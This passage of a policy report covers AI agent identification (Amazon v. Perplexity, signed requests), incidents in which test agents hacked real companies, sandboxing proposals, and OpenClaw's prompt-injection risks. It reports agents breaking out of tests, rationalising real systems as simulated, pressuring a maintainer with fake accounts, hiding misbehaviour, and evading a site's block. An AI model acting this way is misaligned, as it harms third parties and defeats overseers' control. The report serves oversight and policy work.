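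The government itself has been less definite. In October, Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents and warned that attackers would probably breach British cyber defences. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) praised the regulators but complained that no senior figure in government had said how public services should deal with agents acting for citizens. He fears that technology companies will settle the matter in their own interest if ministers wait. The regulators are mainly concerned with harm to consumers, but someone who loses a benefit payment because an agent filled in a form wrongly may need a different remedy from someone who receives the wrong shoes.

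## Identifying agents online: Amazon v. Perplexity and signed requests

British regulators hold a company responsible for the agent it offers, but a website often can't tell which company's agent is visiting, or even that the visitor is an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over a shopping agent that used customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. Unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, this case involved an agent acting for customers who had asked it to shop for them. It still led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how American hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

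### What the Comet agent did

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can compare and buy products. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon therefore sees a browser on the customer's own computer, logged in to the customer's account. Perplexity said that users' credentials stayed on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

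Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser or crawler to a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the string would have let Amazon block the Assistant as well as identify it.

Amazon's complaint alleges that Comet appeared to be Google's Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released an update within 24 hours, which Amazon says was designed to get around the barrier.

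Amazon said it required all agents to act transparently in its store. It also had commercial reasons to keep Comet out, because it was developing its own shopping agents and earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore. Perplexity replied that only Comet's users were using Amazon's servers, and that they were entitled to choose their own software.

### The rulings

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. LinkedIn had tried to use the CFAA against hiQ, but that case concerned public pages. Amazon accounts require a password, so Perplexity could not rely on hiQ's argument.

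In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, but gave it a week to appeal. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and it never took effect.

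Perplexity warned in its appeal that the order would let platforms use criminal law to block rival products that their users had chosen to install. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a joint brief in support of Perplexity with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company breaks the CFAA only if it "accesses" a computer, which the court took to mean entering the system. The law applies to "whoever" does this, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer had entered Amazon's systems with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit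 Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

The worry about users is reasonable, but the rest of the argument is less complete. Amazon had objected that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers steered it (the law firm ZwillGen summarises the exchange). Even if the Assistant is a tool, the company steering it may also be using it. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. He expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does. They might well rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers than on Comet.

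The court ruled narrowly. It did not decide whether Amazon could sue on other grounds or whether an agent has to identify itself. It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed.

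Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. Amazon complained that Meta had never said Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it seemed to keep customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. This is an awkward consequence of the August ruling, because if the customer is the one using Amazon's systems, the customer may also be the one breaking Amazon's terms.

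Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". The second demand makes the first much harder to accept, because a developer has little reason to label its agent if Amazon will use the label to block it.

### What identification can mean

Amazon mainly wanted to know that an agent was using its store and which company had made it. It already knew the customer, because the Assistant was logged in to that person's account. Other websites may have the opposite problem, or know nothing at all about a visitor. It helps to keep apart three things that an agent might reveal:

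| What the agent reveals | What a website can do with it |
|---|---|
| That software is acting, not a person | Apply different rules or speed limits to agents |
| Which company developed or runs the agent | Complain to the company, or block all its agents |
| Which running agent this is, with a way to find the person responsible | Stop that agent alone, or trace harm to whoever set it to work |

A user-agent string that names Comet would cover the top two rows. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that a unique identifier could link each of an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer.

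*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving such an identifier to each instance of a system, which for a chatbot is roughly a single conversation. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up its history. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance, and would come with information such as the system's documentation, a record of past incidents, and links to any agents that the instance had created or that had created it.

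Those links matter because one agent can start many others. In the paper's example, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates more agents through several different AI companies. Each call record includes the calling agent's ID, so the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that police might be able to do this without IDs by tracing internet addresses, so in this case IDs would mainly save time.

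An agent's ID is useful only if others can trust it. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing cryptography can deal with much of this, but it cannot show that the information in the ID is correct. For example, a company could sign an ID that links to documentation it stopped updating a year ago.

Finding the responsible person takes a further step, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. This means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. The website need not see the name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is a legal reason, much as the FAA holds the names behind the serial numbers that drones broadcast.

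A website's operator may also want to know what the person allowed the agent to do. Under proposals for authenticated delegation, users would give their agents credentials that specify limited powers. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) also distinguishes a local identifier, which works only within one organisation's systems, from a global one that others can use across the internet. An organisation would need to match the two identifiers before it could confirm to an outsider that an agent belongs to it.

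Limited credentials of this kind would have helped PocketOS but would not have settled Amazon's dispute. Judge Chesney accepted that customers had given Comet permission, but Amazon complained that it had not given its own.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposal that lets a website check which organisation is behind an automated request. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing parts of a web request. *terms.txt*, published in September 2026, cites Web Bot Auth as an early draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which also published the robots.txt standard. Cloudflare already uses Web Bot Auth to recognise agents.

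Suppose a company with the website agent.example runs a shopping agent that is about to look at kettles on shop.example. The company first creates a key pair, two linked numbers called the private key and the public key. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one. The company publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its website.

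The agent's software then adds three lines to its request for the kettle page. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
GET /kettles
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796400000; expires=1796400060;
    keyid="key-1"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Kx81vQ...:
```

The Signature-Agent line gives the website that holds the key directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, here the name of the shop's site ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent line. It also gives the key's name and a period of validity, in this case one minute. The last line is the signature, which the software calculates from these values with the private key.

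The shop fetches the directory from agent.example, or uses a saved copy, and finds the public key called key-1. It checks that the signature matches the covered parts of the request, that the request is addressed to the shop's site, and that the one-minute limit has not passed. If every check succeeds, the shop knows that the request comes from agent.example and can apply whatever policy it has for that company. If any check fails, it can treat the visitor like any other unidentified program.

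A valid signature proves that someone with agent.example's private key signed those details for this shop within the last minute. That is much stronger evidence of identity than a user-agent string, which any program can copy. An impostor would have to steal the key, and the shop could not reuse the signature to impersonate the agent on another site.

In the example, the signature covers neither the page requested nor anything the agent might order. It does not name the user or show that the user approved a purchase. It also does not show whether the agent will behave well, and a valid signature would not have made the command that deleted PocketOS's database any safer.

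*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that a signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script with access to the key could sign thousands of junk requests. The paper proposes that sites test for a model directly. A site would generate a passage from a private template, fill in random facts, and ask a question that a simple program could not answer by matching words. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the small units of text that models process) per challenge. A spammer could still pay a model to answer and leave the rest to a script, so the test mainly makes abuse more expensive.

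### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the best available survey, found that few did at the end of 2025. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents selected from 95 candidates: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 products for automating business tasks. Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections.

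The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Six used user-agent strings that resembled Chrome's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests with HTTP Message Signatures.

These figures are based on what developers document, because the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. Some of the 21 may identify themselves without saying so publicly, and only four companies sent substantive comments. Some developers may use Chrome-like strings only because they built their agents on Chrome's code, but a website still can't distinguish such an agent from a person by its string.

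The index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally, including the kind that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Its information stops at 31 December 2025, so it can't show how far signing has spread since. Amazon's complaint about Muse suggests that nine months later at least one large developer was still launching an agent that didn't identify itself.

### What the law requires

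Most disclosure laws protect people who might mistake software for a human. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This should cover people who get phone calls from agents. But a shopping agent on Amazon's site deals with a web server, so the article does not appear to require the agent to identify itself to Amazon.

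American state laws have similar limits. California's bot law applies only when someone intends to mislead a person, and Utah requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated content such as text and video, not to an agent's requests to a website.

Official guidance comes closer to the problem but is not binding. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, recommends giving agents identities that link them to a responsible person or department. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes mostly voluntary standards, asked for comments on a paper about how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Both documents mainly cover how companies manage their own agents. For now, a website's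 terms of service are more likely than any of these rules to require someone else's agent to identify itself to the site.

### Privacy, power and evasion

An identifier that stays the same from one website to the next can work like a tracking cookie. Chan and colleagues warn in *IDs for AI Systems* that a long-running agent's activity could reveal a lot about its user. Advertisers could target the agent, and a government could force the company behind it to hand over the user's name. The risk would be greatest for people who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers.

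The paper therefore proposes asking for IDs mainly where an agent can do the most damage, such as when it makes large payments or contacts people. Websites could limit how fast unidentified agents work but should still let them in. This seems a sensible compromise. The privacy objection applies mainly to schemes for tracing an agent to one person. It is much weaker against signed requests like the one above, which name a company that may have millions of users.

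The effect on competition is harder to deal with. Identification makes it easy for a large website to exclude rivals' agents and favour its own, and Amazon has the motive and the size to do so. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August ruling that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". But a website can have legitimate reasons to turn agents away, such as when they overload its servers or buy things that customers then return. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and barred dominant sites from refusing them without a good reason would address both concerns, though none of the parties to the case has an obvious interest in proposing it.

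Intermediaries could gain power too. Web Bot Auth lets any company publish its own keys without permission, but a small shop cannot investigate every unfamiliar company that signs a request and will probably rely on a list kept by a firm such as Cloudflare. A person who runs an agent on a home computer might struggle to get onto that list. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. Such a service would make IDs easier to get without making shops trust them.

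Trusted lists can also include untrustworthy members. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than others, apparently because dubious sites had more reason to want a certificate.

The most familiar objection is that bad actors won't comply. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that Web Bot Auth is ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves. Signing by honest agents partly addresses this, because a site can then examine unsigned requests more closely. This works less well for websites than for drones, because an unsigned request looks like those from the millions of people using ordinary browsers.

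Websites therefore also need ways to recognise agents by their behaviour. Xu and Li recorded 720 website visits by twelve people, six kinds of simple bot and three kinds of agent, all doing shopping tasks. Four classifiers, programs that sort visitors by patterns in their requests and browsing, identified the type of visitor with 95.8% average accuracy. The study is small, and even a modest error rate would lock many real customers out of a busy shop. Developers can also change how their agents behave, as Perplexity's quick update in August 2025 suggests.

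Identification should help more with agents whose developers have nothing to hide, because those agents cause accidents too. OpenAI's public ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests when the company's internal agent entered the Medicare portal. If the internal agent had also signed its requests, Services Australia could have had a record of whose agent it was from the first day, although somebody would still have had to notice the intrusion. Signing would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because nothing along those agents' escape route was likely to sign their requests.

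## Sandboxing requirements after agents escaped their tests

A sandbox, if it works, keeps an agent from reaching a website, whereas identification helps the website deal with an agent that has already arrived. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests that should have been sealed off.

The most important limits on an agent are those on its network access, credentials, files and spending. A tightly closed sandbox blocks every outside connection except the one to the model. It holds no passwords or tokens that work elsewhere, and only files that the agent can damage without consequence. The agent also has no way to pay for anything. This limit matters because in one of the tests, a model looked for money online to pay for a phone number.

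Logging records what the agent did, including its commands, connections and usually its written reasoning. Logging alone does not stop an agent, but a monitor can read the log live and end the test, and people can search it months later. The agent must not be able to alter the log. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.

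### The escapes disclosed after July

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

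In each test, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a made-up company's network. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

In the most damaging case, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the made-up one in its test, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In another case, it published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

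Anthropic's first search also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. According to Anthropic's later assessment of all four incidents, the company found the records in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The news site The Information first reported Meta's case in early August, according to Fortune (2026). Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and blamed an error by Irregular. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) adds that the model modified those systems, but the summary is AI-generated, so this detail needs better support.

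Google took the longest to disclose a breach after learning of it. Its Gemini models hacked three companies in May during another test by Irregular. Google heard about the hacks at the end of July and felt that it did not have to tell the public (Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Google may well have been right about the law, given how narrowly California defines a critical safety incident.

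The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

| Test | General cause | Known harm | Time until public disclosure |
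|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | Internet connection left open by mistake | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records, harmful code on 15 systems | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, January incident | The same | Break-ins that Anthropic considers no worse than the other three | About eight months |
| Meta | The same | Break-in at one company | Unclear |
| Google | Test apparently set up wrongly | Break-ins at three companies, reportedly with no information taken | About four months, including seven weeks after Google knew |
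| UK AI Security Institute | Deliberate internet access | None, according to the institute | Five weeks at most |

Irregular built or ran every test in the table except the institute's. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also blamed an error at the firm for letting its agents reach the internet. Irregular objected that the error was not a "sandbox escape", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The objection is reasonable, since the agents had no barrier to break through, but they still reached systems outside the test and hacked companies.

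The Next Web (2026) called all the incidents one story about a single point of failure. That fits the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and is a good reason to inspect testing firms as well as developers. But it doesn't fit the British incident or the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

### Open connections or reckless models?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It largely accepted Claude's statement that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued the task recklessly.

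Its evidence comes partly from re-running the models from points in the original records, with some details changed. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

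These experiments strongly support limiting access instead of relying on instructions. Better instructions would still help a little. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack.

Isolation also does not remove the cause of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its normal training contributed to the real incidents, but it has not found a single root cause.

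### What developers did themselves

Anthropic paused hacking tests that outside parties ran on unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and added a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

Outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

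- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way round it.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions, and gives limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts that may turn out to be false.
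- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A monitor that checked a record of network connections would be much harder to mislead in this way.

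The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had already delayed a model called Astra in August because hackers might misuse it. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign of a break-in. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. On 26 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. Two days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

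On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may do very little to slow AI directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days. The better argument for such a pause is that it frees staff to fix problems.

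These steps came faster than any law could have. But each company decided for itself when to pause and what would count as a fix. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's permits, the state set the conditions for getting them back.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. By then four of the six companies had disclosed that their models had hacked outsiders during tests. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of control and audit that each company agreed to:

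1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. Companies must also ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

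The first layer specifies a result but not a method, so a company could rely on a sandbox, monitoring or both. The third layer could have caught the open connection at Irregular if someone other than Irregular had done the audit. An evaluator that builds a developer's tests should not also certify that they are safe.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps a law later. The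 FTC might also take action against the company if it had told customers that it was complying.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared warnings could be useful, because when one developer finds an open connection at a testing firm, the firm's other clients should check theirs. But Google and Meta, which both used Irregular, did not sign.

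### Does any law require a sandbox?

It is unclear whether any country's law requires developers to isolate agents during testing, or businesses to isolate agents in use. The American state laws on critical safety incidents deal with reporting. PPC Land describes a federal order of June 2026 that provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models before release, but hacking tests usually happen before the review.

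The EU's voluntary code of practice may come closest to a sandboxing requirement. Its security measures include sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems. The same isolation could also help with a different danger, a test agent reaching the internet. If its powers cover models still in testing, the AI Office can also order a provider to reduce risks.

Elsewhere the idea is still a proposal, as with the British parliamentary committee's call for enforceable containment and Australia's promised security controls.

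### What a requirement would have to specify

Anthropic's list for outside testers is a reasonable first draft of a rule, but a legislature would have to define several things that a private contract can leave vague, starting with which tests the rule covers. Hacking tests with safeguards switched off are the obvious candidates, since they instruct a capable model to break into something. A rule for every test of every model would cover a lot of harmless work.

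The rule would then have to state what the sandbox must block and what evidence would prove that it does. Before each run, the tester could try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and record the result. A regulator could check that record fairly easily, without judging whether a model was deceptive, which is the kind of judgement that makes the state reporting laws hard to apply.

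Such a check would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's, and perhaps Google's. It would not have been enough at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's environment was closed until the agents found a flaw in it. Cases like that need live monitoring and attempts to break the sandbox before the test. In the British test and the Medicare breach, the agents had permission to use the internet, so a rule would need separate conditions for tests with internet access. Anthropic asks whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its declared limits.

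A law would also have to assign responsibility when a developer hires a testing firm. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, which is a sensible default because the developer can withhold the model. The law would also need to set a minimum period for keeping test records. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, it might never have found the January incident.

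It is harder to say who would do the checking. METR has the experience, and Anthropic has given it wide access to records and staff for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. Such access matters because unpublished information can change an assessment. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October, unpublished examples led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR works by agreement with the companies. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has also arranged for specialists from the consultancy Accenture to monitor its development practices from inside, but a company can replace inspectors it pays.

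A government body would be more independent. The UK AI Security Institute is an obvious model, though its own test went wrong, and ITPro notes that Anthropic reportedly left it out of testing Mythos 5.1. An inspector can't enforce a rule if it needs the developer's permission to test. Under an alternative modelled on California's vehicle permits, a testing firm would need a licence to run the riskiest tests, and a regulator could suspend that licence after a failure.

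### The cost of a closed sandbox

Tests are meant to show what a model will do in the real world, but a sealed sandbox is a poor copy of it. Anthropic built a closed replica of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour on the real internet.

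Developers could reduce the problem by building better imitations of the internet, which costs money, or by allowing live access for a few closely watched runs. Neither the expense nor the need for some live runs is a good reason to leave ordinary hacking tests connected. The tests at Irregular were supposed to be offline, so a rule that kept them offline would not have made them less realistic than intended.

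Sandboxing interferes much more with deployed agents than with tests. A coding agent can often work on copies of files without internet access, but an agent that books travel needs the web, a payment card and the user's email, so sealing it off would make it useless. Narrow credentials, a spending limit and a delay on deletions would interfere much less with its work. Deployed agents also usually run with safeguards that testers switch off for hacking tests. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

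Even a good sandbox around each agent may not contain a group of them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on separately sandboxed personal agents that share email, chat and documents. Green thinks a worm could spread among them, because a harmful message could pass from one agent to the next through channels that every sandbox allows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Personal agents would already have one, since people use them to read and answer messages.

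## OpenClaw and models that can hack: restrictions on particular agents and abilities

Sandboxes are a poor fit for personal agents. When OpenClaw, a free personal agent, spread quickly in early 2026, employers and Chinese authorities instead limited who could install it and on which machines. From April, AI developers also began to restrict hacking abilities by choosing who could use their most capable models or by training a model to be worse at hacking.

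### OpenClaw and its weaknesses

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw as open-source software, which anyone may copy, run and change. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and write files, control the mouse and keyboard, and run scripts, according to the Korean business site Bizhankook. It also connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, so a user can text it a request to book a flight or move an appointment.

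Steinberger counted 2 million visitors in the week after OpenClaw's release. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the technology company Tencent, where engineers installed the agent on the laptops of students, retirees and office workers. Chinese cloud companies launched their own versions, and local governments offered grants to start-ups that built on it. OpenClaw had clearly reached far beyond programmers, though none of this shows how many people kept using it.

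The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that security experts saw a "lethal trifecta" of risks. The phrase describes an agent that can read private data, read text written by strangers, and send information over a network. For example, a stranger could email the user a hidden instruction to forward a file of passwords. The agent's model reads the email along with the rest of its input, so it may treat the instruction as part of its task and send the file, even if no software malfunctions. Removing any one of the three abilities would block the theft, but an assistant that handles email needs all of them.

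OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws. ThreatCluster's *Korean Tech Firms Ban OpenClaw Due to Security Breach Risks* lists a critical one, CVE-2026-25253, that could let an outsider run commands on a user's machine. Somebody released a working demonstration of the attack on 27 January, five days before the flaw was officially published.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) mentions data exposure incidents, but the summary is AI-generated and does not specify whose data was exposed or how much. The organisations that limited OpenClaw seem to have acted mainly because of the harm it could do to them.

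### Who could not use it, and where

Three South Korean companies acted first, in early February: the search engine company Naver, Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun (also known as Karrot). Their bans were the first that Korean companies had formally announced on a particular AI tool since the Chinese model DeepSeek appeared a year earlier, according to fnnews (2026). The Chinese notices followed in March.

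| Source of the limit | Who was bound | Devices | Advice or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Its staff | Internal network and work devices | Order |
| Naver and Danggeun | Their staff | Use inside the company | Order |
| Most notices at Chinese agencies and state-owned firms | Staff, including at the largest banks | Office devices | Warning not to install; some staff had to report existing copies |
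| Stricter notices at some agencies and state banks | Certain employees and, by one account, military families | Office computers, and personal phones on the company's network | Order |
| Milder notices at other organisations | Staff who wanted to use it | Probably office devices | Order to get approval first |
| China's industry ministry | Nobody; it addressed users in general | Any | Advice |
| China's central bank | Nobody, as far as is known; it addressed the financial sector | Any | Warning about AI in finance |

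The details of the Chinese notices come from The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), whose sources would not be named because the notices were private. The hardware site 3DTested also reports the requirement for prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* covers the ministry and the central bank.

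"Ban" is therefore too strong a word for much of what China did, although an employee of a state bank may see little difference between a warning from above and an order. The people who queued at Tencent with their own laptops received advice at most. Reuters reported that central regulators had repeatedly warned about OpenClaw while local governments in technology and manufacturing centres promoted it.

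OpenClaw kept growing despite the warnings, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea*. In China, some people began charging to uninstall it. The limits were never meant to stop ordinary people from using the agent, so a fairer test is whether they kept it away from bank records and company secrets. There is no public evidence on whether they did.

Kakao later let OpenClaw users connect their agents to PlayMCP, its platform of tools for AI systems, which includes its calendar, map and music services (Digital Today). This fits quite well with its earlier ban. The ban kept the agent off machines that held Kakao's own secrets, while PlayMCP served customers who had accepted the risk on their own machines. American drone rules similarly let people own a drone but limit where they can fly it.

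### Tiered access to Claude Mythos

Banning OpenClaw does not restrict the underlying model, which the same person can use through other software. Limits on hacking ability therefore have to start with the model.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to members of a consortium, Project Glasswing, as *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (InfoQ, 2026) reported. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. According to Quartz (2026), the company rated the model above all but the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security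 researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

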